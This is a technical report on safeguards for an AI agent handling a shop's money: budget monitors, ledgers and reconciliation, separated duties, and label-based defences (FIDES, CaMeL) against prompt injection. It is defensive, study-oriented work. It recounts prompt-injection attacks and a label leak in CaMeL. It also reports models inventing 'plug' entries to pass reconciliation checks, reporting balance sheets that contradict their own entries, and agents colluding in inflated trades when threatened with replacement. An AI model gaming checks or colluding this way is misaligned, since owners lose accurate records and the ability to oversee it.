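Zhu and Wang show how a refund after a timeout can break a budget that the agents divided correctly. In a version for the shop, two workers each hold 80 dollars:

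| Event | Available | Held | Recorded as spent | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker B pays 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Worker A requests a payment of 80, and no reply arrives | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The monitor gives up waiting and refunds the 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Worker B spends the refund | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Worker A's delayed payment goes through | 0 | 0 | 160 | 240 |

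The available, held and recorded amounts add up to 160 in every row, so the ledger's equation holds, but the shop has paid 240 dollars. Zhu and Wang therefore also require each payment made in the outside world to have exactly one ledger entry that covers it.

The monitor cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late, however long it waits. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the 80 dollars therefore stay charged until the monitor has evidence. When it receives a signed receipt, it records the money as spent. When it receives a signed statement that no payment took place, it releases the money, but only if the payment service also guarantees that it will reject the old request if it arrives later. If neither ever comes, the protocol writes the money off. In the example, worker B could not spend the extra 80 dollars, and the total would stay at 160.

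Retries require another safeguard, because if an agent repeats a payment request after seeing no reply, the service may carry out both requests. Developers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, an identifier that marks both requests as the same payment. The key keeps one service from making the same payment twice, but it does not stop two different payments from using the same reserved money. It also fails if the agent creates a new key for each attempt. Zhu and Wang therefore tie each key to a specific reservation, recipient and maximum charge.

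The protocol requires the monitor to save the reservation to permanent storage before sending the payment request. If the monitor crashes, it can restart, find the money still reserved, and check with the payment service whether the payment went through. If it saved the reservation after sending the request, a crash between the two steps would leave the payment missing from the ledger.

Workers that lose contact with one another cannot safely share a balance, since two of them might each spend the last dollar. Giving each worker its own share in advance is safe, but dividing the remaining $20 among eight workers leaves each with $2.50, which is not enough to buy the tape. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets workers transfer unused shares when they are in contact. A worker that has used up its share and remains cut off may have to refuse payments forever.

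Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that every payment passes through a service that follows the protocol. They also checked the design with software that explores possible sequences of events, and ran two processes while deliberately crashing them. The limit held in the cases they tested, and the tests caught a version they had made faulty by having it refund money after a timeout. They did not test the protocol in a production system.

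### Limits that no code enforces

A limit written in a settings file has no effect unless some part of the program checks it. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker used an access key that an Australian consultant had left in a published project. The attacker sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The charges exceeded both the account's budget of about 7 US dollars and a separate spending cap of 1,400 dollars.

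Researchers who specialise in spending limits make this mistake too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) present a system in which an agent attempts a task, an independent check decides whether it has succeeded and a declared budget limits the attempts. When they applied their own methods to the paper, they found six places where it declared a limit that nothing enforced. One was an assumption in one of their theorems. The theorem's logic can still be correct, but the result does not apply to a program that does not satisfy the assumption.

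They also analyse a way in which an enforced limit can fail to bound the total. Suppose the shop's agent works in three steps (choose a supplier, place an order, confirm delivery) and may attempt each step three times. If a failure at a later step can send the work back to an earlier one and restore its attempts, the limit of nine attempts no longer holds. Giving each step its own limit on such repairs does not help, because two steps can keep sending work back to each other while both appear to have repairs left. Bhardwaj and colleagues require a single repair limit R for the whole process. If step v may make m<sub>v</sub> attempts, then

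total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m<sub>v</sub>.

With two repairs, the shop's agent can make at most 3 × 9 = 27 attempts. The owner can work this out before the run starts, but also needs a maximum cost per attempt to turn it into a limit on money. If that maximum is 50 cents, the run can cost at most $13.50.

Bhardwaj and colleagues enforce the spending ceiling both during and between attempts, and they reserve part of the budget so that an agent that runs out of money can still write down its progress. A later audit of their software found three checks that took the value they were testing from the component under test. A spending monitor would have the same defect if it relied on the agent's own report of its spending.

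### What the ceiling covers

Total spending stays within the budget, regardless of what the agent does or why, if every charge passes through the monitor and the monitor follows three rules. It must reserve enough before each charge, make each reservation atomic, and keep counting a payment against the budget while its outcome is uncertain.

The ceiling holds only for the unit and period that the budget specifies. Under a token limit, the cost in dollars can still rise if the provider raises its prices or the agent switches to a more expensive model. A limit of 500 dollars a week allows 26,000 dollars a year. If the budget resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent could spend 500 dollars just before the reset and another 500 just after it. An owner who wants to limit the loss over a longer period needs a second budget that covers that period.

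A budget for money and compute does not limit other kinds of harm. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report had permission to write to the company's billing databases. A limit on paid calls would have reduced the bill and probably shortened the disruption, but even one call within the limit could have damaged a record.

A budget also does not guarantee that the agent spends the money well. The shop's agent could spend all 500 dollars on paper bags that nobody needs, or pay the wrong party, without exceeding the limit. A tight limit can also stop useful work. In an experiment by Ye and Tan, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. Under the tighter limits, the agents used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%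 without the budget. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents with a budget also received regular updates on how much remained, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the limit from the effect of telling the agents about it.

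## What do ledgers, stock counts and separated duties add?

A spending cap limits how much money the shop's agent can lose, but the owner can't use it to check whether the paper bags arrived or whether the books match what happened. Accountants have older tools for this: double-entry ledgers, reconciliation with bank statements and stock counts, and separation of duties, which prevents any one person from carrying out a whole transaction.

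### One purchase in two sets of books

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts, and the changes add up to zero. Accountants call the two sides debits and credits. If debits are positive and credits negative, an entry that changes account i by x<sub>i</sub> must satisfy

Σ x<sub>i</sub> = 0, summing over all accounts.

If the balances add up to zero at the start, they still do after any number of such entries. Accountants check this with a trial balance, which lists and totals every account's balance.

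Suppose the agent buys 20 boxes of paper bags at 4 dollars each. The boxes arrive with an invoice on Tuesday, and the agent pays on Friday:

| Event | Stock | Bank | Owed to supplier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes arrive with the invoice | +80 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| The agent pays | 0 | −80 | +80 | 0 |
| Both together | +80 | −80 | 0 | 0 |

The budget equation would show only that 80 dollars are gone. The ledger also shows what the shop bought and that it owed the supplier money from Tuesday to Friday.

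The stock ledger counts boxes instead of dollars:

opening + received − issued = closing.

If the shop had 40 boxes at the start of the week, received a delivery of 20 and used 15, it should now have 45. The two sets of books can also check each other. If every box cost 4 dollars, the stock account started at 160 dollars, gained 80 for the delivery and lost 60 for the boxes used. That leaves 180 dollars, which matches 45 boxes at 4 dollars each.

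Company accounts have to satisfy more equations of this kind. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) lists several, including that assets must equal liabilities plus equity and that this year's opening balances must match last year's closing ones. An ordinary program can check these equations exactly, but language models are much less reliable. Panda gave models financial statements from large US companies, some with planted errors, and a checklist of relationships to examine. In nine of the fourteen complete test runs, the model flagged 95 to 100% of the correct statements as wrong, while in one run it raised no false alarms.

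### What a balanced ledger can hide

The zero-sum rule accepts any entry whose two sides match, whether or not the transaction took place. It also cannot detect a missing entry, because removing an entry that sums to zero leaves the total unchanged. All the errors below leave the ledger balanced:

| Error | Example in the shop | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted transaction | The agent pays 80 dollars and records nothing | The bank statement |
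| Wrong account | The agent records the bags as a repair bill | The invoice, or a count that finds 20 boxes too many |
| Offsetting errors | The agent records a payment of 80 dollars as 90 and takings of 50 as 60 | The bank statement, compared line by line |
| Invented entry | The agent records a delivery that never came | A count of the shelves, or the lack of a delivery receipt |

A quick reconciliation would not reveal the offsetting errors either. They change the bank account by 10 dollars each in opposite directions, so the ledger's closing balance still matches the bank's.

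Before paying, businesses catch many of these errors by matching the order, the delivery receipt and the invoice. If the shop ordered 20 boxes, received 18 and got an invoice for all 20, the match fails, and the monitor can hold the payment until someone explains the missing 8 dollars' worth of bags. An invoice for goods that nobody ordered also fails. But matching quantities and prices would not catch a false account number, so the trusted-source rule is still needed for that.

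A reconciliation can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. If the shelves hold 25 boxes instead of 45, the cause could be theft, a burst pipe or a false entry. The evidence also has to be independent of the agent. If the agent writes the order, the delivery receipt and the ledger entry, their agreement shows only that the agent was consistent.

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson turned these business practices into a model of computer security. Its central concept is the well-formed transaction, a program that takes records from one valid state to another. Users can change protected records only by running approved programs. In the shop, the agent would have no tool for overwriting the bank balance and would instead call a payment program that writes both sides of the entry or neither.

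A separate procedure checks that the records are valid, which can include comparing them with the outside world. If the records pass this check at the start and every approved program preserves validity, they remain valid. However, the approved programs will accept a false delivery report if it has the right form, so businesses have to repeat the physical checks.

Some frauds pass even those checks. Suppose an employee takes 20 boxes home and records them as issued. The stock equation still holds, and the count agrees with the ledger. The model therefore requires separation of duty. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which records, and the list must divide sensitive jobs between people. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge teaching text, gives the example that the person who enters new stock should not also check it out, because they could adjust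 both entries. Stealing the boxes would then take two employees working together.

The model also requires a log from which an auditor can reconstruct every transaction. Whoever certifies a program as sound may not run it. Programs that take in outside data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it. For the shop's agent, this rule would apply to every invoice that arrives by email.

Clark and Wilson also had a technical reason for putting integrity first in business. They argued that the lattice model, which military security rules followed, is not sufficient to describe integrity. The model gives data and users ordered labels and allows information to flow only in permitted directions. A clerk with permission to write to the accounts, for example, satisfies the label rules whether they enter 80 dollars or 800. To judge the change, the system must check which program made it and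 who else had to agree. Clark and Wilson held that protecting a business's secrets, such as the shop's customer list, takes a different mechanism from keeping its accounts correct.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) proposed a way for software to enforce separated duties that closely resembles paper controls. A paper payment voucher collects signatures as it moves between desks, so each clerk can see who has already signed. Similarly, a monitor can record which account placed an order and refuse an approval from the same account. A breach is visible within a single run, so the monitor can enforce the rule exactly, provided that different accounts belong to different parties.

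### When the bookkeeper is an agent

In *AccountingBench* (2025), Penrose Labs had language models close a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Errors compounded over the following months until the balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars (quoted in Public Accountant, *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, 2025).

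The models kept passing the required reconciliation checks while the books got worse. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Penrose is quoted as explaining that models can pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which Penrose had explicitly told them not to do. Commenters added that human bookkeepers also make such entries, known as plugs.

A plug goes undetected when the check covers only totals and the bookkeeper can write the entries behind them. A stricter check would require each entry in the ledger's bank account to match a different line of a bank statement that the agent cannot edit. An invented payment would then have no matching line. A real payment recorded under the wrong heading would still pass, so the monitor would also need the invoice.

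The 2025 scores are out of date, but newer tests show that models still make errors that a balanced ledger hides, even as their arithmetic improves. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests models on writing accounting entries for crypto-asset transactions. When scored on the best of three attempts, they got every asset quantity and 97.8% of the amounts right. The remaining errors were mainly wrong accounts and missing lines. The best model's mean score was 77.43%.

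*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, using marking criteria written by experts. The best of the nine models tested in July, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Newer models have come out since. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a failure that matters for a monitor, in which a model correctly identifies a discrepancy and then omits or contradicts it in the final entry.

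Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, counted individual errors. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. Across 480 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash left out 1,033 entries and added 584 that did not belong, but made only 202 arithmetic errors. It also cited the wrong documents for 3,890 entries, so an attempt to match entries with invoices would fail.

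Four of the six models often reported a balance sheet that did not follow from their own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model reported the right one in only 6.7%. When Tumpati and colleagues told three of the models where their totals disagreed and let them revise once, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

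The same feedback made models worse at identifying contradictions between the source documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's success at this fell by 52 points and Qwen 3's by 17, while Gemini 3 Flash's 13-point fall was not statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile the figures when they should have reported a problem. A monitor that rejects any unexplained difference could have the same effect on the shop's agent. Letting the agent leave a difference unresolved and refer it to the owner would be safer.

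Fixed rules can also work better than agents for auditing. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the accounts of synthetic Brazilian companies and priced missed errors and false alarms in reais. In their first study, a program of fixed rules cost an average of 9,140 reais per audit, compared with 12,331 and 13,955 for two agents. The difference was statistically clear only for the costlier agent. The agents could run the same rules as a tool, but in about 40% of audits they used up their tool calls without reporting anything.

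In a later study of 60 synthetic companies with scanned documents, one arrangement combined fixed rules with an agent that searched for further errors, which added 9 real findings and 123 false alarms. Using the same model only to transcribe the pages, and leaving all the checking to the rules, cost less for 54 companies and no more for the rest. Theodoro and Theodoro treat all these results as exploratory, partly because agents in the first study could read a file that held clues to the planted errors.

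Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had the company's model Claude run a small shop with real goods and customers in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. If a customer takes a drink and sends the money to a nonexistent account, the shop can end up with no record of a sale, and its ledger still balances. A stock count would reveal the missing drink, and the bank statement would show that no payment had come in. The agent also sold some items for less than they cost. Reconciliation would not flag those sales, because the entries would be accurate.

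### Can two copies of one model separate a duty?

An owner might have one agent prepare payments and a second approve them. This helps only to the extent that the second catches what the first gets wrong:

P(error gets through) = P(first agent errs) × P(second agent misses it, given that the first erred).

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads 50 of every 1,000 invoices. A checker that misses one in ten of these errors lets 5 through. But a copy of the same model, reading the same invoices, may misread the same ones. If it misses nine in ten of the errors, 45 get through. The checker's accuracy on the cases that mislead the first agent therefore matters more than its general accuracy.

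APEX-Accounting results suggest that the overlap is partial. Models often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another, so a second copy would not always repeat an error. But Mercor reports that on 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded on any attempt. The scores do not measure how often a second copy would catch an error, because two failed attempts can contain different mistakes and checking an answer is a different task from producing one.

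Copies can also be vulnerable to the same manipulation, so a malicious email that both agents read may persuade both. An approver that reads only the first agent's summary avoids the email but has no independent evidence.

The two agents may also cooperate in something they should refuse. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain in which language models ran all the firms. The researchers told the agents running two rival roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached 20,000 dollars of revenue in 30 days. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, each agent sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at 1,000 dollars a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded 30,000 dollars of revenue. Trades of this kind took place in all three runs.

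None took place when Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, because it refused the proposals. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. These results show that a proposal's success can depend on which model receives it, so using a different model is not a safeguard in itself. However, three runs per pair is a small sample, and the agents ran competing firms, with neither assigned to check the other.

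These trades would also pass the usual reconciliations, since the goods changed hands and the invoices matched the orders. Independent prices were a better check. In a version with a profit target, two GPT-6 Astra agents made inflated trades in all three runs when the coffee they bought stayed on the books at its purchase price, but in only one when the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end. They then tried to influence the market price. In a separate test, adding a one-sentence audit warning or ban on fraud to the prompt stopped the inflated trades, whereas Penrose's explicit instructions had not stopped the plugs.

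### Separating the duties in software

Approval can instead come from a fixed program or a person. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) studies a system for agents that run commands on a computer, with separate components for planning, approval, execution and audit. The approval component applies written rules and does not call a language model. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. The experiments do not cover agents that collude.

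Separate roles are not enough if the approved action can change before it runs. An early version of Jing's system approved a description of the action without checking the file that would carry it out. In a live test, two of seven attempts to change the action after approval deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file that carries out the action, none of the seven ran. The system had also allowed agents to reuse old approvals, so Jing made each one valid only once.

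Approval to send 80 dollars to one supplier must not cover sending 80 dollars to another. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, built a prototype that ties each approval to the exact payment, including its recipient and route. They tried 36 synthetic attacks, including altered recipients, expired permissions and reused approvals. All of them succeeded when the agent could pay directly, 20 succeeded against a simpler set of checks, and none succeeded against the prototype. The tests used prepared cases without a live language model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often real agents would cause such problems. Gong and colleagues also point out that a payment ledger cannot establish whether the approver understood the decision or whether the supplier delivered.

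In the shop, the agent could place orders while whoever unpacks the delivery records what arrived. A fixed program could then match the order, receipt and invoice, and pay only into the account the owner has stored for that supplier. The owner would compare the bank statement with the ledger. A second copy of the model could still look for oddities, but no payment would depend on its judgement alone.

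All these checks need complete records, but ordinary software faults can lose some records. Jing had several processes write to the same audit log at once. The log lost 9.66% of its records with two processes, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the processes take turns cut the losses to zero in every test, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing added a separate check to count them.

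Jing's log recorded approvals and actions, not money, but the same fault could affect a ledger shared by the shop's eight workers. If the ledger stores both sides of each transaction in one record, losing a record removes both sides, and the remaining entries still balance. The bank statement would reveal the missing payments later. Numbering each entry before writing it, as businesses do with cheques and invoices, would let the monitor spot the gap in the numbers straight away.

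## How do information-flow labels block leaks and hijacked actions?

The shop also needs labels on its data, because ledgers and stock counts can't show that a customer list was stolen or that a payment request came from a stranger's email. The monitor must work out a label for whatever the agent derives from that data, then check the labels before each tool call.

### How labels combine

In a 1976 paper, Denning arranged labels in a lattice, a set ordered by restrictiveness in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Information may flow only to equally or more restrictive labels, so anything computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels.

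For secrecy, a label can list the people who may read the data. A shorter list is more restrictive, and the join of two lists is their intersection. Suppose the owner and the clerk may read the shop's price notes, while the owner and a supplier may read a contract. A text that draws on both documents gets the label

{owner, clerk} ⊔ {owner, supplier} = {owner, clerk} ∩ {owner, supplier} = {owner}.

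The clerk may not read the contract and the supplier may not read the notes, so only the owner may read the combined text.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how this rule prevents a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but doesn't have permission to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

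For integrity, the simplest lattice has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and untrusted is the more restrictive:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

If the agent works out an order from the owner's instructions, the stock ledger and a stranger's email, the order is untrusted, although two of its three sources are trusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who might have written the data. Costa and colleagues combine these lists by union, since anyone who could alter one input could affect the result.

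A monitor can check for both leaks and hijacked actions by labelling each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines the customer list, labelled (trusted, {owner}), with a stranger's email, labelled (untrusted, {owner, stranger}), the result is labelled (untrusted, {owner}). The agent may show the result to the owner, but it may not send it to the stranger or base a payment on it.

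### FIDES step by step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds these labels to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public. Each tool labels the data it returns. A mail tool, for instance, can mark an outsider's email as untrusted and list its sender and recipients as the permitted readers.
2. FIDES has no precise way to tell which messages influenced the model's answer. It therefore gives the answer the join of the labels on everything the model received.
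3. If the answer is a tool call, FIDES checks the labels on the call and on each argument against the rules for that tool. It runs the tool only if the call passes.
4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. The loop then starts again.

The check in step 3 uses the two rules from the start of the report. A consequential call, such as a payment, requires

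(label of the call) ⊔ (labels of all its arguments) = trusted.

A call that sends data through a channel requires

R ⊆ S,

where R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set who may read the data. The model has no part in either check, so a persuasive email can change what the agent requests but not whether the request passes.

On its own, this design is too strict to be useful. Once the shop's agent has read one stranger's email, the whole conversation is untrusted, and FIDES would block every later order and payment. Costa and colleagues therefore keep restricted data out of the conversation. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation's current label, FIDES stores it in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, sees only the variable's name. It can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES substitutes the contents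 just before the call runs.

The planner can also send a variable to a second model, which has no tools and works in isolation. The second model's answer goes into a new variable. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the three latest emails. The agent makes three calls:

1. read_mail(3), which stores the emails in *mail*
2. ask_isolated_model("Summarise these emails", *mail*), which stores the answer in *summary*
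3. send_mail(owner, *summary*)

The planner never reads the emails, so its decision to send the message and its choice of recipient are trusted. The text of the summary remains untrusted. An instruction hidden in an email could make the isolated model return an empty or misleading summary, but it could not redirect the message or add a payment.

Separate labels for the call and its arguments let developers decide which arguments must be trusted. For example, they might require a trusted recipient for an email but allow untrusted text. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues checked only whether the decision to call the payment tool was trusted and ignored the labels on its arguments. If the owner asked the agent to pay an emailed invoice, the isolated model could extract a false account number and this check would still allow the payment. The shop would also need to require that at least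 the account number be trusted.

Sometimes the planner has to read the data to decide what to do next. FIDES lets it open a variable, but the contents then taint the conversation and restrict later calls. Developers can relax this restriction for answers that carry only a few bits, such as yes or no.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Like FIDES, it builds on the dual-LLM pattern, a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023 to separate the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

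- The planner receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model has no tools. It extracts information from the data that the program passes to it.
- The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and before each tool call it runs a policy function that allows or denies the call.

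Separating the models protects the list of steps but not the data that goes into them. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel cannot add a step to the program but can receive the message. The tags show that the address came from the channel, so a policy function can refuse to use it.

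The two designs differ most when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose the owner writes: "Read today's mail. If a customer complains about a late order, send me a summary."

| Step | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planner chooses one call at a time | The planner writes the whole program first, including an "if" for the complaint |
| Read the mail | FIDES stores the emails in a variable | The interpreter stores the emails with their tags |
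| Look for a complaint | The isolated model answers, and the planner opens the answer to decide what to do | The quarantined model answers, and the program branches on the answer |
| Planner's context | Now untrusted | Still trusted |
| Send the summary | Passes, because the owner may read all the emails | Passes if the policy function accepts the owner as a recipient |

FIDES and CaMeL can both do this task. If the last step were an order for 20 boxes, FIDES would block it because the planner had opened an untrusted answer. CaMeL could also block it, because the interpreter applies the label of the "if" condition to the steps inside the branch.

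CaMeL and FIDES differ even more on open-ended requests such as "deal with today's mail". CaMeL's program can handle only the cases that the planner foresaw. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planner in FIDES can read the emails and choose its next step accordingly, but reading them restricts its later actions.

### What the labels guarantee

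Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. Let d be the contents of the data stores that the tools use, and let g be the combined effect on them of the operations the agent has carried out so far. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every run and every such pair,

d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

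If the agent's operations stay the same and only the secrets change, nothing public may change. An agent that emails the customer list to a stranger violates this rule, because a different list would produce a different email.

Explicit secrecy does not cover information revealed by the agent's choice of operations. For example, the selective agent emails a supplier on Friday only if the shop is short of cash. If the email always has the same wording, sending it has the same effect whatever the cash figure is. The agent therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, even though the supplier can tell whether the shop is short of cash from whether the email arrives.

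Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially require a ban like Schneider's "no send after file read". Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover clues such as the timing of calls or the size of messages. The proof treats the model as deterministic, and the threat model assumes that the user, system instructions and tool descriptions are trustworthy.

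CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a leak in its interpreter. In a version of the attack for the shop, a program starts with two public variables, *a* and *b*, both true. It then runs three steps:

1. If the bank balance is above 10,000 dollars, set *a* to false.
2. If *a* is true, set *b* to false.
3. If *b* is true, email a stranger.

When the balance is high, step 1 sets *a* to false and labels it secret. Step 2 does nothing, so *b* stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, *a* is still true and public, step 2 sets *b* to false, and no email goes out. The stranger learns whether the balance is high, although the condition in step 3 has a public label both times. The interpreter labels a variable only when it runs the step that changes it, so it misses the leak through step 2, which it skips when the balance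 is high.

The same system can still give a stronger guarantee for a particular program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent that works with private notes and a public email. The agent's interpreter marks an answer as private if any of its inputs is private. For the example plan, the check blocks every message the agent tries to send, however the quarantined model behaves. This amounts to noninterference, but only for that plan.

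### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how many planted instructions succeed.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the label checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's own scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reject these because the scoring can count calls that the monitor blocked and messages that the rules allow.)

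The basic agent with checks was therefore as secure as FIDES, and the benefit of hiding data in variables lies in the tasks that the agent can still complete. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. It includes results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same period:

| Model and design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
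| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. The exception was travel, where many tasks need only tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text. Hiding the text therefore brought no benefit there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

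Some of the remaining failures are intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted, even when its contents are genuine.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports rerunning CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. Completed attempts fell from 32 of 48 with CaMeL's policies off to 18 with them on using GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 using MiMo-v2.5. Among attacked runs that finished, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 588 with the policies on, and in 617 of 622 even with them off.

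CaMeL did so well without its policies partly because many of the attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would not normally include. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program has no payment step for an attacker to exploit. The high blocking rates on this benchmark are therefore due in large part to planning before reading, and are weaker evidence about the label checks.

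In one exception, CaMeL's planner was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so it wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, this gave the attacker control over the agent's actions even though the planner had never read the file.

These results do not show which system is better, because the models and policies differ and, with only 16 banking tasks, the margins of error on CaMeL's completion rates exceed 20 percentage points. Both systems complete many fewer tasks when they enforce their rules.

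Labels also cannot establish whether a document is trustworthy once the user has told the agent to obey it. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested its own agent, Randori, which can mark selected data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the agent's ability to trust the file stopped the attack, but it also caused legitimate tasks of the same kind to fail.

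### Planning around the rules

When a call fails a label check, the monitor can request a person's approval instead of refusing the call. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes without help and how often it needs approval. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason for reading the contents and list the calls that will follow.

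Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose an email lists ten items that the shop should order. The owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate orders. The owner has to read the email carefully, though, because endorsement would also cover an eleventh item that an attacker had slipped in.

With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

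| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Many deployed agents already ask for approval before consequential actions, as in the first row, and an agent with labels asks less often than they do. The approval counts cover only tasks that the agent completed and are based on the assumption that the person approves every legitimate request.

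The improvement over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed more approvals. It also costs more to run. On the banking tasks, GPT-4o cost an average of 3.9 cents per task with Prudentia, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 0.4 cents with the basic agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

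### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to read a password file and post its contents as a comment.

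In the demonstration, the model reads the report directly and may follow instructions in it. The agent is allowed to open the password file, but the file's contents are private, so reading them makes the conversation private too. When the agent tries to post a public comment, the monitor stops the call and asks a person. If the instruction had been to overwrite a project file, a different rule would have stopped the agent, because the file-writing tool does not accept requests influenced by untrusted text.

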